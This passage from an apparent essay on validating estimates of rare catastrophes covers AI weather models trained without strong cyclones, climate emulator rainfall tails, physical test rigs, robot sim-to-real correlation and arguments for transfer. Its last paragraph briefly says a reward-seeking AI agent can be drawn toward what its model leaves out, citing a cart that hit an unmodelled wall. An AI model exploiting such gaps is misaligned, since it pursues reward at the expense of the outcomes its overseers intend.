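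Suppose that a disease kills every fish in one week out of 10,000, after which the owner restocks the pond. The forecaster's one-week predictions will still be within 0.005 in the other 9,999 weeks, but the equation gives the disease no chance of occurring. Nabergall and colleagues agree that missing mechanisms can change everything, and give the ozone hole as an example. The hole came from chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds in the presence of CFCs, and a model without those reactions could not have produced it from any starting conditions.

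### Withholding the strongest storms

A tester can imitate an unseen catastrophe by withholding the worst events in a real record from a model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, some without Category 3 to 5 cyclones either anywhere or in one ocean basin, and tested them on Category 5 cyclones from later years. All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones anywhere could not accurately forecast the Category 5 ones. Versions trained without strong cyclones in just one basin could forecast Category 5 cyclones there with some skill, which suggests that they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

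This kind of test has an advantage over one in an artificial world, because nobody had to write the mechanism that produces the storms. However, Sun and colleagues tested forecasts of individual storms, and a model could accurately forecast a storm that had begun to form and still give a wrong estimate of how often such storms occur.

The tester also has to know what to withhold. If the tester withholds Category 5 cyclones, weaker versions of them remain in the record. A model that learns to forecast Category 5 cyclones from those weaker storms has shown that it can extend a known mechanism. The hidden route in World B has no weaker version in the log for a model to extend.

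A builder could approximate the problem by simulating a plant with ten mechanisms and withholding each in turn from both the logs and the documentation. Comparing the estimate with the true probability each time would show how well the estimator allows for omissions. An estimator that always assumed its list of mechanisms was complete would do badly. But a good result would apply to a real plant only if the mechanisms its engineers had overlooked resembled one of the ten, and the builder can choose those ten only from mechanisms somebody has already thought of.

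### Million-year storms from an emulator

Dam engineers need to plan for rainfall far more extreme than any in the record. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, studied whether a climate emulator, a fast model that imitates weather or climate data, could help. Their emulator, ACE2, was trained on most of an 83-year reconstruction of past weather. They used it to generate 10,560 years of weather for the contiguous United States, then estimated the rainfall and temperature levels that would be exceeded as rarely as once in a million years.

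The simulation covered enough years to check the statistical methods by counting how often rainfall exceeded a given level. For levels exceeded once in 1,000 or 10,000 years, a tail fitted to the 499 wettest days at each location agreed closely with the simulated record. Fitting the wettest day of each year, the more common approach, gave levels much too high in the places with the most extreme rainfall. For levels exceeded once in a million years, the standard error of the 499-day fit was generally below 15%, except where the tail was heaviest.

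That 15% describes how well Paciorek and Cooley know the emulator. Their "critical assumption" is that the emulator mimics real weather well, and they write that checking this for the most extreme events is by definition difficult or impossible. The emulator produced heavier rain than any in the 83-year record, so it wasn't just repeating that record, but this doesn't show that it produced such rain at the right rate.

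The emulator's tail may be lighter than the real one, as Paciorek and Cooley acknowledge. The fitted tail had an upper limit at 56% of the locations, while earlier studies generally found that rainfall has a heavy tail with no limit. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that the earlier studies may have reached this result because their fits included too many less extreme days.

A small difference in the tail could matter a great deal. Suppose daily rainfall exceeds 10 cm once a century in both the emulator and reality, and the amount above 10 cm follows a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale of 1.5 cm. If the emulator's tail has a shape parameter of −0.1, its rainfall will exceed 19 cm about once in a million years. If the real tail has a shape parameter of +0.1, real rainfall will do so about once in 11,000 years, or 90 times as often. An 83-year record would contain only about one day above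 10 cm, which is far too few to distinguish the two tails.

Some emulators work in conditions they weren't trained on. Wang, Barthel Sorensen and Sapsis (2025), in *GEN²*, trained one on a single simulated run of severe global warming and used it to predict three milder scenarios. Its estimates of the temperature fluctuation that is exceeded 2.5% of the time had a typical error below 0.5°C in every scenario. But the training and test data came from the same climate model, so the same equations produced both. An event that happens 2.5% of the time is also common enough to check directly.

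### Physical devices and robots

A tester can replace the artificial world with a physical device. *Causal chambers as a real-world physical testbed for AI methodology* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2025) describes two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. Researchers can change some variables, measure others, and check by experiment which variables affect which. The data come from real air, light and sensors, but the tester still has a known causal model to compare with an estimator's answer.

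At one trial per second, measuring a one-in-a-million chance to within 10% in such a device would take about three years. The tester could instead combine the measured rates of more common steps, but the reference value would then depend on how those steps fit together.

The devices are useful test beds because their physics is well understood. Good results on them would show that an estimator can cope with real noise and imperfect sensors, but not that it can allow for a mechanism nobody knew about, because the researchers chose systems whose main mechanisms they already knew.

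Robotics researchers check simulators by comparing simulated and real performance. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation systems on a robot in a laboratory and in a simulation of that laboratory. With the simulator settings from an earlier competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, mainly because the systems had learned to slide along simulated walls, which the real robot couldn't do. Tuning the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) later reported strong correlations between simulated and real performance for robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*.

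A high correlation is a good reason to use a simulator to choose between robots for everyday tasks. But Kadian and colleagues could find the sliding problem because it affected ordinary runs. An error that mattered only once in a million runs would have had almost no effect on the correlation.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the simulated probabilities are right. If every robot had accidents exactly 1,000 times as often in reality as in the simulator, the correlation between the two accident rates would still be 1.

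### The case for expecting transfer

Tests in artificial worlds still have some bearing on real ones. Real catastrophes follow the same physical laws as ordinary events, and many combine familiar steps, such as a leak and a failed alarm. An estimator that has learned how failures combine in many different test worlds may well estimate a new combination correctly. The cyclone and climate results show that some learned models can transfer when the laws stay the same and only the place or conditions change.

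Records of similar systems can also cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of. The cosmic-ray argument works without a list of the ways a collision might destroy a planet, because it relies on a vast number of natural collisions that have done no visible harm. 1,000 plants that have run for 30 years without a flood provide about 11 million plant-days. If the days are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3 in a million on the plants' average daily risk, whatever the mechanism. A new plant could still differ from the others in some way that matters, but an engineer can look for such differences.

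Diverse test worlds help because different builders are likely to overlook different things. Ord and colleagues make the same point about independent arguments, and praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using three. First, any tiny black holes would quickly decay. Second, if they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge. They would have to lose it for the collider's black holes to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are not. Third, even if they didn't decay and could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

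If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance of a mistake common to all three, the chance that all three are wrong is at least one in 1,000. The same limit applies to builders who share a textbook or a simulator, so a tenth builder with the same training may help less than a second builder from another field.

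Engineers can also watch for signs that their list of mechanisms is incomplete. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against the smaller, more common disasters it also predicts. Suppose an omitted mechanism causes a catastrophe on one day in 100,000 and a minor incident on one day in 1,000. A log of 10,000 days will probably contain no catastrophe, but it will almost certainly contain at least one incident that the known mechanisms can't explain. Engineers can then raise the estimate or stop the plant before identifying the missing mechanism.

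The case for transfer is strongest for equipment that changes slowly and exists in large numbers, such as pumps. It is weaker for a newly released AI agent, which may have little relevant record and may behave differently after each update. An agent that searches for reward can also be drawn towards whatever its model leaves out, as happened when the cart ran into a wall that its model did not include.
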